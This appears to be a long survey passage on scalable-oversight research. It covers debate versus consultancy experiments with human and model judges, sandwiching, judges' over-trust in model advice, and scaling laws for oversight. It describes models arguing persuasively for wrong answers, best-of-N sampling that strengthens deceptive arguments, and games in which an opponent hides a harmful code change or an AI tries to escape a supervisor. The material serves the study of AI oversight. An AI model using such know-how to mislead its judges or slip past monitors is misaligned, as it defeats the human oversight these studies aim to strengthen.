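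This experiment marks the transition from human to model debaters because it used both, and they led to different conclusions. The results with debating students favored debate over consultancy, while those with GPT-4 gave no reason to prefer it. Researchers had started using models as debaters before the models could debate as well as the people they were replacing.

Michael and colleagues saw a trend in the contrast, with debate getting better and consultancy getting worse as debaters become more skilled. If so, debate would become more useful as AI systems became more dangerous. But the trend is based on only two points, GPT-4 and a group of students and researchers, who differ in many ways besides skill. The samples were also small. If the sessions are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-4 runs from about 15 points in favour of consultancy to about 10 points in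 favour of debate, which just about includes an advantage for debate as large as the one with human debaters. The human result is also borderline, with a p-value of 0.049 after the researchers allowed for differences between judges. They had introduced consultancy partway through the study, when the mix of participants had changed.

They nevertheless concluded that researchers should start building AI debaters, because their positive result had a weakness. A dishonest debater might have some very effective strategy that the students had not discovered, in which case the 84% figure was too high. Finding such strategies would take far more practice than people could put in.

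### Making the models more persuasive

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used language models for every debater and consultant, and both people and models as judges. Debates lasted three rounds. In each round, both debaters wrote up to 150 words without seeing what the other was writing. Consultants could write up to 300 words per round, so that judges read about the same amount under either protocol. The software checked each quotation against the story and marked it verified or unverified.

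They used two methods to make a debater model more persuasive without retraining it. In best-of-$N$ sampling, the debater writes $N$ versions of its argument. A second model, which cannot see the story, reads each version next to a stock reply from the opponent and estimates how likely a judge would be to side with the debater. The debater submits the version with the highest estimate. In critique-and-refinement, another model writes several criticisms of the draft, and the debater rewrites its argument in response to the one that looks most helpful. Sampling worked better, with gains levelling off at around 16 versions.

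To measure persuasiveness, Khan and colleagues held a tournament between 20 debaters, which they made from four language models with different amounts of sampling and criticism. They gave each debater an Elo rating, as in chess. If two debaters have ratings $E_1$ and $E_2$, the first should win with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_2 - E_1)/400}}.$$

GPT-4-Turbo with 16 versions had a rating of 141 and GPT-3.5-Turbo with 16 versions had a rating of $-60$, so GPT-4-Turbo should win about 76% of their debates. Researchers can calculate these ratings from which debater the judge preferred, without knowing the correct answers. This matters because the questions on which people most need help will have no answer key.

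Khan and colleagues then had each debater argue against a copy of itself on new questions. The judge picked the correct answer more often when the debater had a higher rating. Greater persuasiveness helped both sides, but it helped the side with the correct answer more. In consultancy, the judge became less accurate as consultants got better at winning approval. Khan and colleagues suggest that models trained by RLHF already argue well for true answers and badly for false ones, so choosing among many drafts mostly improves the false arguments. In a debate, an opponent who has read the story can attack those arguments, but a consultant has no opponent.

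The main test used GPT-4-Turbo with 16 versions. The 21 human judges, selected from 30 recruits, made 953 judgments on 47 questions. They were right 88% of the time in debates and 78% in consultancies. On a separate batch of questions, people who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time. GPT-4-Turbo, judging without access to the story, scored 76% with debate, 54% with consultancy and 48% unaided.

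Debate beat consultancy by 22 points with model judges and by ten with human judges. The ten-point lead is better evidence for debate, because the model judge did so badly with consultancy that almost any protocol would look good by comparison. In the late 2024 talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a member of the New York University team said that the model judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time. If that is right, its 54% accuracy means that it accepted roughly 94% of correct answers and 86% of wrong ones.

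The link between persuasiveness and accuracy was weaker when a different model from the judge chose among the drafts. Khan and colleagues also tested two lower-rated debaters with human judges. Accuracy was lower than with GPT-4-Turbo, as expected from their ratings. But the two debaters produced very similar results despite being 139 rating points apart, so ratings from model judges are only a rough guide to what persuades people.

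At least part of debate's failure with GPT-4 in 2023 must have come from something other than the model's weakness, such as the instructions, the format or bad luck with a small sample. Khan and colleagues, whose debate experiment succeeded in 2024, had strengthened their debaters with sampling and criticism. But in their first preliminary trial, in November 2023, they used neither technique, and their model was GPT-4-32k, the same one Michael and colleagues had used. Debate already beat consultancy with human judges in that trial.

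Even the improved debaters were far from ideal. Khan and colleagues read every debate that a human judge had got wrong and found that in 67% of them the debater with the correct answer had used its evidence poorly, usually by missing a decisive passage. In the human debates at New York University, the figure was 46%. The comparison is loose because different people classified the debates, but it is a reason not to treat 88% for the model debates against 84% for the student debates as proof that models had overtaken the students. Khan and colleagues also hired no human debaters and used different judges and questions.

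### What changed between no benefit and a clear one

| Study | Who argued | Rounds | Judge's view of the story | Accuracy with debate | Accuracy in comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | Hired writers | 1 | 90 seconds with the full text | 68–72% | 72–74%, quotations only |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Hired writers | 2 | Up to 5 minutes with the full text | 72% | 75%, quotations only |
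| Michael and colleagues | Students and researchers | 2.7 on average | Debaters' quotations | 84% | 74%, consultancy |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | 3.8 on average | Debaters' quotations | 78% | 80%, consultancy |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | GPT-4-Turbo | 3 | Debaters' quotations | 88% | 78%, consultancy |
| Khan and colleagues, model judge | GPT-4-Turbo | 3 | Debaters' quotations | 76% | 54%, consultancy |

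Michael and colleagues got their positive result with human debaters, so the switch to models cannot explain why debate started to help. They suggested three reasons: their debates could always go on for another round, which discouraged lying; judges could ask questions; and judges could not read the story for themselves.

Later results count against the first two, though not conclusively. Khan and colleagues ran debates with and without questions from the human judge, and accuracy was the same. This surprised them, since a judge who asks questions can steer the debate towards whatever puzzles her. Their model judges did best after only one or two rounds. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), which used debaters trained for the task, found the judge equally accurate after one turn and after two. Neither result on length shows that human judges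 would do as well with short debates, particularly against a skilled liar.

The remaining difference is the hidden story, which lowers the baseline that debate has to beat. Judges who can skim the text and read well-chosen quotations already get almost three-quarters of the questions right, so arguments can add little. Judges who cannot see the text start close to 50%. The studies also used different comparisons. Parrish and colleagues compared arguments plus quotations with quotations alone, whereas the later studies compared two advocates with one. Two advocates can easily help a judge more than one does, even if adding arguments to quotations doesn't help.

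There is slight evidence that it would still fail the first. When Khan and colleagues gave GPT-4-Turbo, as judge, only the debaters' quotations, it was considerably more accurate than when it also read their arguments. The arguments mainly helped the side with the wrong answer. People may judge in a similar way, since 13 of the 16 human judges who returned a questionnaire said they relied mostly on quotations. The two null results from 2022 may therefore have been correct about what they measured. If so, a debater helps most on these questions by finding the right passage, which is also what the models of 2023 and 2024 did worst.

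### Reasons for using models, and their limits

Irving and Askell wanted people to play the debaters only until machines could. The availability argument is that machines now can. The realism argument is that people will have to supervise AI systems, so experiments should use them where possible. The two arguments rest on four claims: that models can argue in prose, that they are the kind of system people will have to oversee, that researchers can vary their skill, and that they lack human tells.

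#### Models can argue in prose

Khan and colleagues mention a 2019 study in which model debaters could only select sentences from a source text. Five years later, models were writing rebuttals that helped people answer questions about stories they had not read.

But a model that can write a passable rebuttal on request has not necessarily learned to win debates. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate between systems that train against each other until neither can improve, and they conjectured that honesty would then be the best strategy. Giving GPT-4 the rules and asking it to debate tests a general-purpose assistant on an unfamiliar game. Trained debaters may succeed where it fails, and even if it does well, training might uncover tricks that it didn't use.

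Picking the best of 16 drafts is a small step towards training, since it favours whatever the judge is likely to reward, but it does not change the model. Khan and colleagues also trained GPT-3.5-Turbo on transcripts of the debates between students at New York University. Its rating improved but remained below that of Claude 2.0, another general-purpose model. *Empirical Progress on Debate* concluded from the work up to 2024 that models were still not very good at debating or judging, and that training them properly would probably take a great deal of human feedback.

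#### Models are the kind of system to be overseen

Human debaters get tired, misread stories and want to stop. Findings about them may depend on such things, in which case they would not carry over to machines. Experiments with GPT-4 at least produce findings about a language model, including its habit of repeating itself, which experiments with students would not have revealed.

However, these experiments were meant to inform the supervision of later, more capable systems, and GPT-4 was a stand-in for those systems, just as the students were. Which was the better stand-in in 2023 depended on the purpose. GPT-4 was the obvious choice for learning how language models behave in a debate. But the students, despite being human, were better for testing whether a judge can withstand a skilled deceiver, because they could deceive people and GPT-4 mostly could not. Using GPT-4's results to predict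 how consultancy would fare with stronger models would have led to overly optimistic predictions.

One advantage of using models instead of students is that researchers can repeat an experiment with a newer, more capable model and see whether the result holds, as Carro and colleagues did in effect in 2026. Each repetition brings the stand-in closer to the system it represents, but the next model remains untested.

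Neither human nor model debaters provided a real capability gap between debater and judge. In Khan and colleagues' main tests with models, GPT-4-Turbo was both debater and judge, and the debaters knew more only because they had access to the story. The team had also tried having a weaker model, Claude 2, judge stronger ones, as oversight will eventually require. On general-knowledge exam questions, Claude 2 was no more accurate with the arguments than without them. They suspected that Claude 2 was not good enough at weighing arguments and recommended trying again with better models.

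#### Researchers can vary a model's skill

Of the four claims, this one makes the best case for models, because experiments with people can hardly vary the debaters' skill at all. The central question about any oversight method is whether it gets better or worse as the supervised system improves. Michael and colleagues could compare only two levels of skill, and only by comparing human debaters with a model. Khan and colleagues compared 20 levels. They could also have a model argue against a copy of itself, so that neither side won just because its debater was more talented, which can always happen when two students debate.

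Researchers can test debater skill only up to the level of the best model available. Irving and Askell suspected a threshold for judges, and there may be one for debaters too. Accuracy might rise with debaters' skill, then fall once they became good enough to exploit the judge. The rise in accuracy among 2024 models cannot rule that out. Khan and colleagues rightly call their result weak evidence about debate between ideal players.

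#### Models lack human tells

Researchers running debates between humans had to guard against small cues that could reveal who was lying. Liars tended to take longer to write, for instance, so Michael and colleagues showed the judge the debaters' latest speeches only when both were ready.

Language-model debaters lack the tells of human debaters, but judges can catch them in other ways. In feedback sessions, the human judges shared tips for catching GPT-4. They suggested asking it to summarize the whole story, since the summary might reveal the correct answer, asking it about the other answer, and looking for quotations unrelated to the point being made. Another tip was to instruct it like ChatGPT and threaten to vote against it unless it replied only with quotations. Much of this worked because developers had trained GPT-4 to be helpful and honest, which conflicts with a dishonest debater's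 job.

Khan and colleagues met the same conflict in a more extreme form. On exam questions, a model that had to defend a wrong answer would often concede or point out the errors in its own case, and rewriting the instructions did not fix this. These concessions make debate look more effective than it is. If the debater with the wrong answer always concedes, the judge is right every time, and the experiment measures only the debater's honesty. In real use, the judge could not rely on a concession from a system that was mistaken or willing to deceive.

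Khan and colleagues recommended QuALITY partly for this reason. A long story usually contains passages that seem to support the wrong answer, so a model will argue for it more readily. The remedy works, but the best evidence for model debaters therefore comes from questions chosen partly because models will argue for the wrong answers.

The problem remains when researchers start to train debaters. Michael and colleagues warned against using only models that had already learned to be helpful and honest. The dishonest debater would then argue less well than it could, and the honest debater would never have to learn to answer a very convincing lie. Such lies might first appear in a much more capable system, against opponents that had never been trained to refute them.

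## Consultants and assistants: one model advising one person

In everyday use, a person usually consults a single language model, and no opponent points out its mistakes. To find out whether people can still get reliable answers this way, researchers need a model that knows more than the person, and someone who knows more than the model. Ajeya Cotra, of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed this arrangement in 2021 and called it sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts try to get good work out of the model. They may question or retrain it, but without using any help from the experts, including anything the experts have written. The experts only check the results at the end.

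Suppose people without medical training want a model to give only sound medical advice. Its training text included more medical research than any doctor could read, but also discredited research and the opinions of strangers on the internet. The non-experts might ask the same question in many ways and keep only the answers that the model gives consistently and supports with sensible reasons. Doctors then review those answers to catch mistakes that might otherwise be discovered only when they hurt someone. The non-experts in this experiment represent future supervisors, who will have no doctors to ask.

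### Ten people and a chat window

In 2022, Bowman and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, ran the first test of sandwiching, in a simplified form. Participants could talk to the model but not retrain it, and questions with known answers replaced the experts. The study used the simplest oversight method available, in which people asked a chat assistant whatever they liked and then chose an answer.

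Five people worked on MMLU, a collection of exam questions from school, university and professional subjects. Another five worked on QuALITY, where they had five minutes to answer each question about a story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. Everyone answered 100 four-option questions with the assistant, then another 100 without it.

| Who answered | Exam questions | Timed story questions |
|---|---|---|
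| Person alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model alone, best method tried | 66% | 67% |
| Person with model | 75% | 77% |
| Combined vote of four people with the model | 78% | 86% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90% | 94% |

The model alone did best when it wrote out its reasoning 20 times and used the answer from the version that a second model, trained to predict human preferences, rated highest. People who talked to the model still scored about ten points higher.

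According to their notes, participants came to trust the model on single facts and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. Some asked for facts and definitions before asking about the question itself, so that a wrong answer would not sway them. Others cleared the conversation and asked about each option separately, as true or false, to see whether the model contradicted itself. With the stories, they asked for quotations and searched the text for them. The model usually accepted corrections, even when the participant was wrong.

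Bowman and colleagues excluded one participant from each group of five. Without help, one had scored 84% on the exam questions and the other 89% on the stories, both better than the model. The exclusion makes sense because sandwiching requires people who know less than the model, but it also removes the people the model was least likely to help. The researchers also told participants the correct answer after every question, which no future supervisor could count on. Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy, since when the combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right on 81% of the exam questions and 88% of the story questions.

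Bowman and colleagues' study needed only ten hired people, a chat window and two existing sets of questions. Because the model could already hold a conversation, nobody had to write claim trees or arguments by hand, and the answer keys removed the need for experts. The study also showed that some questions were too hard for the person or the model alone, but not so hard that the model was useless. This made studies combining people and models practical, because researchers could test an oversight method on real people without hiring others to play the AI system.

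### Three forms of consultancy

The assistant in that experiment gave its own answers. The consultants in the debate studies of 2023 and 2024 mostly did not. Three forms of consultancy have since come into use, and they can make the same judge look very different:

- In *assigned consultancy*, the experimenter tells the consultant which answer to argue for, and picks the wrong one half the time.
- In *open consultancy*, the consultant argues for the answer it would choose itself. Kenton and colleagues liken the protocol of Bowman and colleagues to this form.
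- In *double consultancy*, two separate consultants argue for opposing answers and the judge reads both, but neither consultant ever sees what the other has written. It is debate without the rebuttals.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, so that a judge who rejects one must choose the other. Let $q$ be the share of questions on which the consultant argues for the correct answer. Let $a$ be the probability that the judge accepts a correct answer and $b$ the probability that she accepts a wrong one. Her accuracy is then

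$$q\,a + (1-q)(1-b).$$

A judge who always believes the consultant has $a = b = 1$, so her accuracy is $q$. In assigned consultancy, $q$ is 50%. In open consultancy, it is the consultant's own accuracy, which in Kenton and colleagues' experiments was 88% for questions about a hidden text, 84% for questions without one and 71% for questions with images. In double consultancy, the two consultants disagree, so she cannot believe both, and choosing between them at random gives 50% accuracy.

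The choice of form can decide whether debate looks good. Take the model judge in Khan and colleagues' study, which scored 76% with debate and 54% with an assigned consultant. Now suppose that the consultant had picked its own answers and been right 88% of the time. If the judge had still accepted roughly 94% of correct answers and 86% of wrong ones, it would have scored

$$0.88 \times 0.94 + 0.12 \times 0.14 \approx 0.84,$$

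and debate would have come out eight points behind. The judge would have been no better at spotting errors, since it would still have accepted 86% of them. This is only an illustration. The questions that a consultant gets wrong are likely to be the difficult ones, so its errors may be harder to catch than those of a consultant who argues for the wrong answer on instruction. A fair comparison would also tell the debate judge which answer the model preferred.

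Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out in *Confirmation bias* that assigning the consultant's answers produces as many cases of wrong advice as of right advice, so researchers can measure both equally well. But people who use a model in practice see the model's own answer, and they usually know that it tends to be right. Assigned consultancy cannot show how that knowledge affects them.

Double consultancy separates two possible benefits of debate: hearing both sides and hearing each side attack the other. If debate beats assigned consultancy but not double consultancy, the rebuttals added nothing. According to Recchia and colleagues, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* introduced double consultancy and found it the hardest of its baselines to beat.

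### Measuring the reward for honesty

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) criticises assigned consultancy as too weak a baseline. It argues that if debate beats this baseline, that shows that always hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time. That is worth knowing, but it does not help anyone choose the best of several protocols.

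They do not think open consultancy solves the problem, and they illustrate this with an imaginary protocol called OpenTrust, in which an AI system chooses an answer and the judge always believes it. On a sample of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so OpenTrust would score over 90% on judge accuracy. It would beat any protocol with a weak judge, even though its own judge would not be supervising the AI system.

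Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues therefore propose to measure how much an AI system gains by arguing for the truth. They call this the agent score difference:

$$\text{ASD} = \log p_{\top} - \log p_{\bot}.$$

Here $p_{\top}$ is the probability that the judge gives the correct answer after the system argues for it, and $p_{\bot}$ is the probability that the judge gives the wrong answer after the system argues for that one. The two need not add up to 1 because they come from separate conversations. If a judge believes an honest consultant with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference between the natural logarithms of these probabilities is about 0.29. Under OpenTrust both probabilities are 1, so the difference is zero and the system has no incentive to argue for the correct answer.

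The measure matters for training because a system that learns to win the judge's approval will argue for the truth where the difference is positive and for the falsehood where it is negative. Fabien Roger, who introduced the term "open consultancy" in 2024, had this kind of training in mind. His consultant picks a side and is rewarded according to how likely the judge thinks that side is to be correct. Most later experiments, including those of Kenton and colleagues and of Recchia and colleagues, leave out the training and just ask a model for its answer, so they test debate against a weaker opponent than the one Roger proposed.

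In a small study that used only models and 100 mathematics problems, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues found that debate gave the greatest advantage to honesty. Consultancy did worse than letting the judge answer unaided, and worse than a protocol in which the judge read one argument and could not ask questions. Sudhir and colleagues suspect that the conversation gave the consultant a chance to manipulate the judge. Participants in Bowman and colleagues' experiment believed the opposite about their own questioning, but the judge here was GPT-4o-mini, a small model, and people may be harder to manipulate. The measure also shares a weakness with the debate experiments, because it works only if a model told to lie does so about as well as one that lies without being told to.

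### Advice that is usually right

Recchia and colleagues ran two mixed studies of open consultancy with OpenAI models from 2023. They were interested in two biases that could harm human supervision. Automation bias is the tendency to assume a machine's answer is correct and pay too little attention to evidence against it. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. A person who knows that a model is usually right is susceptible to both.

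For the first study, the researchers recruited 192 people online. Each answered four questions with two options, one each on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The participants had little relevant knowledge, and their first guesses were right 55% of the time. They then questioned GPT-3.5, with the tips that Bowman and colleagues' participants had found useful, and answered again. The researchers had picked the questions so that the model, asked directly, got exactly three of each person's four right. Half the participants also read two arguments written by a model, one for each answer, before questioning GPT-3.5.

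After the conversation, participants were right 71% of the time. This was a large improvement on their guesses, but significantly worse than the 75% they would have scored by copying the model's answers.

Participants correctly answered 72 of the 192 questions that the model had got wrong before the conversation. In 20 of these cases, the model argued for the correct answer during the conversation. In 40, participants caught the model contradicting itself or pieced together the correct answer from its replies. The other 12 were mostly slips and lucky guesses. The overall figures imply that participants gave wrong answers to about 18% of the questions that the model had got right.

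People therefore overruled about 38% of the model's wrong answers and 18% of its right ones. They could tell the difference to some extent, but not well enough. From the formula for judge accuracy, a judge does better than someone who copies the consultant only if

$$\frac{1-b}{1-a} > \frac{q}{1-q}.$$

When a model is right three times out of four, the person it advises must be more than three times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one to do better than accepting every answer. The participants were about twice as likely.

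Reading arguments for both answers did not significantly improve the overall gain in accuracy. Participants who read them scored 73%, and those who did not scored 69%. But when the model was wrong, those who had read both arguments were more accurate. They also raised their odds on the model's answer less, about threefold on average, compared with fivefold for the others. The researchers had not planned the analysis of wrong answers in advance, so it needs repeating, but reading both arguments may have a benefit that is mostly not visible in the overall score. Those who had read both arguments did worse on another measure, which rewards probabilities close to the truth. The others had trusted the model more, which usually helped because the model was right 75% of the time.

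#### Twenty minutes of research

Participants in the first study spent about seven minutes on each question and could not look anything up. For the second study, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they read an answer by GPT-4, again right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes checking it online. Half of them also received a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up. For one question, they had to decide which of two Lojban sentences better translates "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". The sentences differed in one word, and the list included both versions of that word.

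The lists did not help. Participants who had them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those who did not. Scores varied so little from person to person that a substantial benefit would have shown up. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggestions were likely to help a non-expert. Among the first 67 people to finish, those with the lists did slightly worse. For the remaining 39, the researchers changed the instructions and added a $15 bonus for each correct answer, and the disadvantage disappeared.

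More worryingly, doing the research made participants more confident in the model's answer, even when the answer was wrong and even with the bonus. Their confidence rose less when the model was wrong, so the research had some value, but it should have lowered their confidence in wrong answers. Recchia and colleagues think that participants took support for any one of the model's claims as support for its conclusion. A wrong answer in law or medicine usually contains many true statements, and someone who checks those first will confirm them.

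Ten more people did the research without seeing any answer from the model. They averaged 73%, about the same as the people with help, but their scores were much more spread out. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen the model's answers, and two scored 50% and 58%. One explanation is that the advice pulled scores towards the 75% that people would have got by copying it, which helped the weakest participants and held back the best. Ten people are too few to establish this, and the researchers had not assigned them at random.

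### Where the gains of 2022 came from

Bowman and colleagues' participants beat their model by a wide margin, while Recchia and colleagues' participants fell short of theirs. To find out why, Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the earlier data. On the exam questions, people whose final answer was correct had sent the model 4.5 messages on average, compared with 5.6 for people whose final answer was wrong. A second dataset from the same researchers showed a larger gap, 3.6 against 5.8. If cross-examination had produced the gains, one might expect longer conversations to have led to the correct answer more often.

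Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants followed a simpler strategy, which was to answer the questions they knew and copy the model on the rest. A rough calculation supports this. Suppose a participant knows some answers and picks at random among the four options for the others. To score 57% alone, she must know about 43% of the answers. If she then copies the model on the remaining 57%, and it is right on 57% of those, she scores

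$$0.43 + 0.57 \times 0.57 \approx 0.755.$$

The participants scored 75.4%. The match with the calculated score is partly luck, because the calculation assumes the model does as well on questions a person cannot answer as on those she can. But it shows that people could have made the whole gain without catching any of the model's errors.

The message counts do not prove that they did. Hard questions lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes, and questioning the model may have helped on those questions. The explanation also works less well for the stories, where the same calculation gives 72% while participants achieved 77%, and Recchia and colleagues found no link between conversation length and outcome. Participants could check the model's quotations against the text, which may have let them do some real supervision.

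### What happens as models improve

If the gains came from people's own knowledge, they will shrink as models improve. A participant who knows 43% of the answers adds more than 18 points to a model that is right 57% of the time, but only two points to one that is right 95% of the time. She adds nothing once the model knows everything she does, which is the situation scalable oversight is meant for. Recchia and colleagues came closer to that situation by choosing subjects their participants knew little about, and the advantage of adding a person disappeared.

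A better model also makes it harder for a judge to improve on accepting every answer. If the model is right 90% of the time, she must be more than nine times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one, and at 99% she must be more than 99 times as likely. A judge who falls short of this lowers accuracy, even if she catches some serious errors. Average accuracy is therefore a poor measure of oversight when models are nearly always right, and researchers need to report separately how often people catch the model's errors.

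Participants in the first study who succeeded mostly did so by noticing the model's contradictions. That method depends on a flaw in the models of the time, and it would fail against a model that is wrong but consistent or one that deceives competently.

Adding a second model to argue the other side does not necessarily remove the bias. A judge in a debate may already know or guess which answer the system favours. Recchia and colleagues give the example of a judge who must decide whether a powerful model is telling the truth when it claims to share its developers' goals. If the model has been right about nearly everything else, she may believe it before the debate begins. They recommend testing for this by showing judges the model's own answer first and seeing whether the oversight method still helps. In 2025 they knew of no published experiment in which human judges did better with such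 a method than with open consultancy from a modern frontier model.

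## Judges: weaker models in place of people

Using a language model as the judge makes an experiment less like the situation it is meant to study, because oversight methods are meant to extend human judgment and no human is judging. Using models as debaters had the opposite effect, since human debaters had been standing in for models.

Weaker models can be useful judges because the gap between a weak model and a strong one may roughly resemble the gap between a person and a superhuman system, so a protocol that helps the weak model judge well might help the person too. Researchers can't make a person less capable, but they can vary the gap between models by choosing a smaller judge or a larger debater, and measure accuracy each time. They can also show the judge everything the debaters see, so that the gap comes from its weaker reasoning, which is much closer to the situation scalable oversight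 is meant for.

In some settings the weaker model is the actual supervisor, not a stand-in for a person. Developers already train models on ratings from other models, and some plans for supervising very capable AI systems would have a trusted weaker model do the checking. If a weaker model judges badly in an experiment, that is direct evidence about such plans, whatever it implies about people.

### Nine tasks and four judges

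Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested weak model judges on a much wider range of questions than earlier debate studies had used. Gemini Pro 1.5 played the debaters and the consultant. Of the four judges, Gemma 7B was the weakest, GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 were roughly level in the middle, and Pro 1.5 itself was the strongest. The study used 128 questions from each of nine existing collections, and every question had two possible answers.

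Three of the tasks kept the information asymmetry of the earlier studies by hiding a text from the judge. The text was a QuALITY story, a Wikipedia article or an expert's explanation of a hard science question. Five tasks had no hidden text, so the judge's only disadvantage was being a weaker model. These covered exam subjects, school mathematics, very hard science, logic puzzles and questions that invite popular misconceptions. The ninth task used college-level questions with images, which only Pro 1.5 could judge.

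Debates lasted three rounds, and each debater submitted the most persuasive of four drafts. Debate beat assigned consultancy on every type of task. The table compares debate with direct answering, where the judge saw only the question and the two answers. This is the harder comparison, and a protocol has to beat direct answering to show that it improves the judge's decisions.

| Judge | Article hidden from the judge | No article |
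|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

Debate clearly succeeded only on questions about an article hidden from the judge. Every judge did better on those questions when it could read the article than it did with debate. On the image questions, debate and direct answering did not differ significantly.

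In the other column, the two middle judges matter most, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to use the arguments and Pro 1.5, which was judging copies of itself, was no weaker than the debaters. One of the middle judges showed a small gain and the other a null result. Kenton and colleagues concluded that debate brought little or no benefit over direct answering on these tasks.

The researchers varied the set-up to see whether something else was limiting debate's performance. Cutting the debate to one round, using a single draft, or giving the judge worked examples made no significant difference. Asking the judge to reason step by step before its verdict tended to lower accuracy or leave it unchanged. The researchers suspect that weak judges followed their own reasoning and ignored better reasoning from the debaters.

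They also read 24 debates that Pro 1.5 had judged wrongly, all from tasks without an article. Twelve were about logic puzzles, which ask, for example, whether a cat called Fae is herbivorous, given a list of made-up rules. In 11 of these, the judge had made a logical error of its own, often after the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument. A patient person working on paper might well have used that correction, so these failures are better evidence of the model's limits as a stand-in than of a problem with debate. The 12 errors on popular misconceptions were more varied, and half involved ambiguous questions.

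Kenton and colleagues suggest another reason the judges gained so little. Developers train and select language models largely on answering questions directly, so the models are unfamiliar with judging debates, while people are far more used to hearing two sides of an argument. If this is right, the weak results without an article come partly from the models' training, and training the judges for the task might improve the results.

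### When the strong model chooses its side

Assigned consultancy is a weak baseline, so Kenton and colleagues also compared open consultancy with *open debate*, where one debater argues for the answer it chooses and the other argues against it. In open consultancy, the judges were about as likely to accept the consultant's answer when it was wrong as when it was right. In open debate, they rejected many more of the wrong answers, but also more of the right ones.

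Debate's advantage in overall accuracy disappeared. On the tasks with a hidden article, open consultancy did better. On the others, the strongest judge was about equally accurate with either protocol, and the weaker judges did worse with debate. Kenton and colleagues still saw an advantage in debate, because a judge that approves a strong model's mistakes during training will reinforce them. How much accuracy is worth giving up to avoid this depends on how harmful the mistakes are, which exam questions don't measure.

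Stronger debaters helped the judges only slightly. Kenton and colleagues rated five debaters by how often they persuaded the judge, as Khan and colleagues had done. When the judge could not see the article under debate, debates between higher-rated debaters led to somewhat more accurate verdicts. On tasks without a hidden article, there was hardly any trend. A judge that cannot see the article depends on the debaters for facts, so a better debater can help it more.

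### Measuring the effect of the capability gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to put numbers on the gap. They treat oversight as a game between a supervisor and an opponent that tries to get past it. Each model receives two Elo ratings for a game, one for each role, and the ratings predict wins by the same formula as in Khan and colleagues' tournament. The new part is a rule that links a model's rating in the game to its general ability $g$, for which they used its score on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models:

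$$E(g) = \begin{cases} E_1 & \text{if } g \le g_1 \\ E_1 + \alpha\,(g - g_1) & \text{if } g_1 < g < g_2 \\ E_2 & \text{if } g \ge g_2. \end{cases}$$

Below $g_1$ a model is too weak to play at all, and above $g_2$ further ability makes no difference, as with two perfect players of noughts and crosses. In between, each point of general ability adds $\alpha$ points to the rating. For example, if $\alpha = 0.5$ and a judge wins half its games, a judge with 200 more points of general ability would have a rating 100 points higher and win with probability $1/(1 + 10^{-0.25}) \approx 0.64$.

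In the debate game, the judge plays against the debaters and wins by picking the correct side. Engels and colleagues used 20 questions from each of four collections. On three of the four, the judge's rating rose with its general ability, while the debaters' rating stayed flat. Presumably a more capable model argues better for both the truth and the falsehood, so the improvements cancel. On the fourth, both ratings were mostly flat.

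If the debaters' rating really is flat, a judge does worse when it is weaker, but not when the gap grows because the debaters are stronger. That would be very good news for debate, since AI systems will get much more capable and people will not. But the evidence comes from 80 questions and from models that researchers had only prompted to debate. The pattern also doesn't hold for oversight in general. In another of the researchers' games, the opponent hides a harmful change in a computer program and the supervisor has to spot it. Opponents gained more from general ability than supervisors did, mainly because more capable models more often wrote a change that worked.

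Engels and colleagues went on to study chains of supervisors, where a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes trusted and checks the next. Here the weak model is the actual supervisor. Suppose the final system is 400 points more capable than the first judge, the two are evenly matched in the game, and ratings in both roles rise one for one with general ability. A single check would succeed 50% of the time. With one intermediate model halfway between them, each check would succeed about 76% of the time and both would succeed about 58% of the time, so adding a step can help even though every step has to succeed.

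"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" used fitted slopes to estimate how often oversight would succeed when the overseer is rated 400 Elo points below the model it oversees. The estimates were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the party game Mafia, 10.0% for a program-checking game, and 9.4% for a role-play about an AI system trying to escape. Debate's lead comes mostly from the scoring, because a judge who picks a side at random wins half of all debates, while random players almost never win the other games. The estimates also go beyond the data, since the most capable model in the study scored only 274 points above the least capable one.

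### A critic that knows more than the judge

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate helps a weak judge that can see the whole problem. In their format, a strong model proposes a solution and argues for it. A second copy of the model, the critic, decides whether it agrees and explains why. A weaker model from the same family then judges whether the solution is correct. Neither debater has to defend an answer it would reject. The paper compares this format with open consultancy, which has no critic.

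The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 abstract puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 collection. The main measure was macro-F1, which averages the judge's scores for identifying correct solutions and for identifying incorrect ones, so a judge that accepts everything scores poorly. If a proposer is right 60.8% of the time, such a judge is 60.8% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 0.378.

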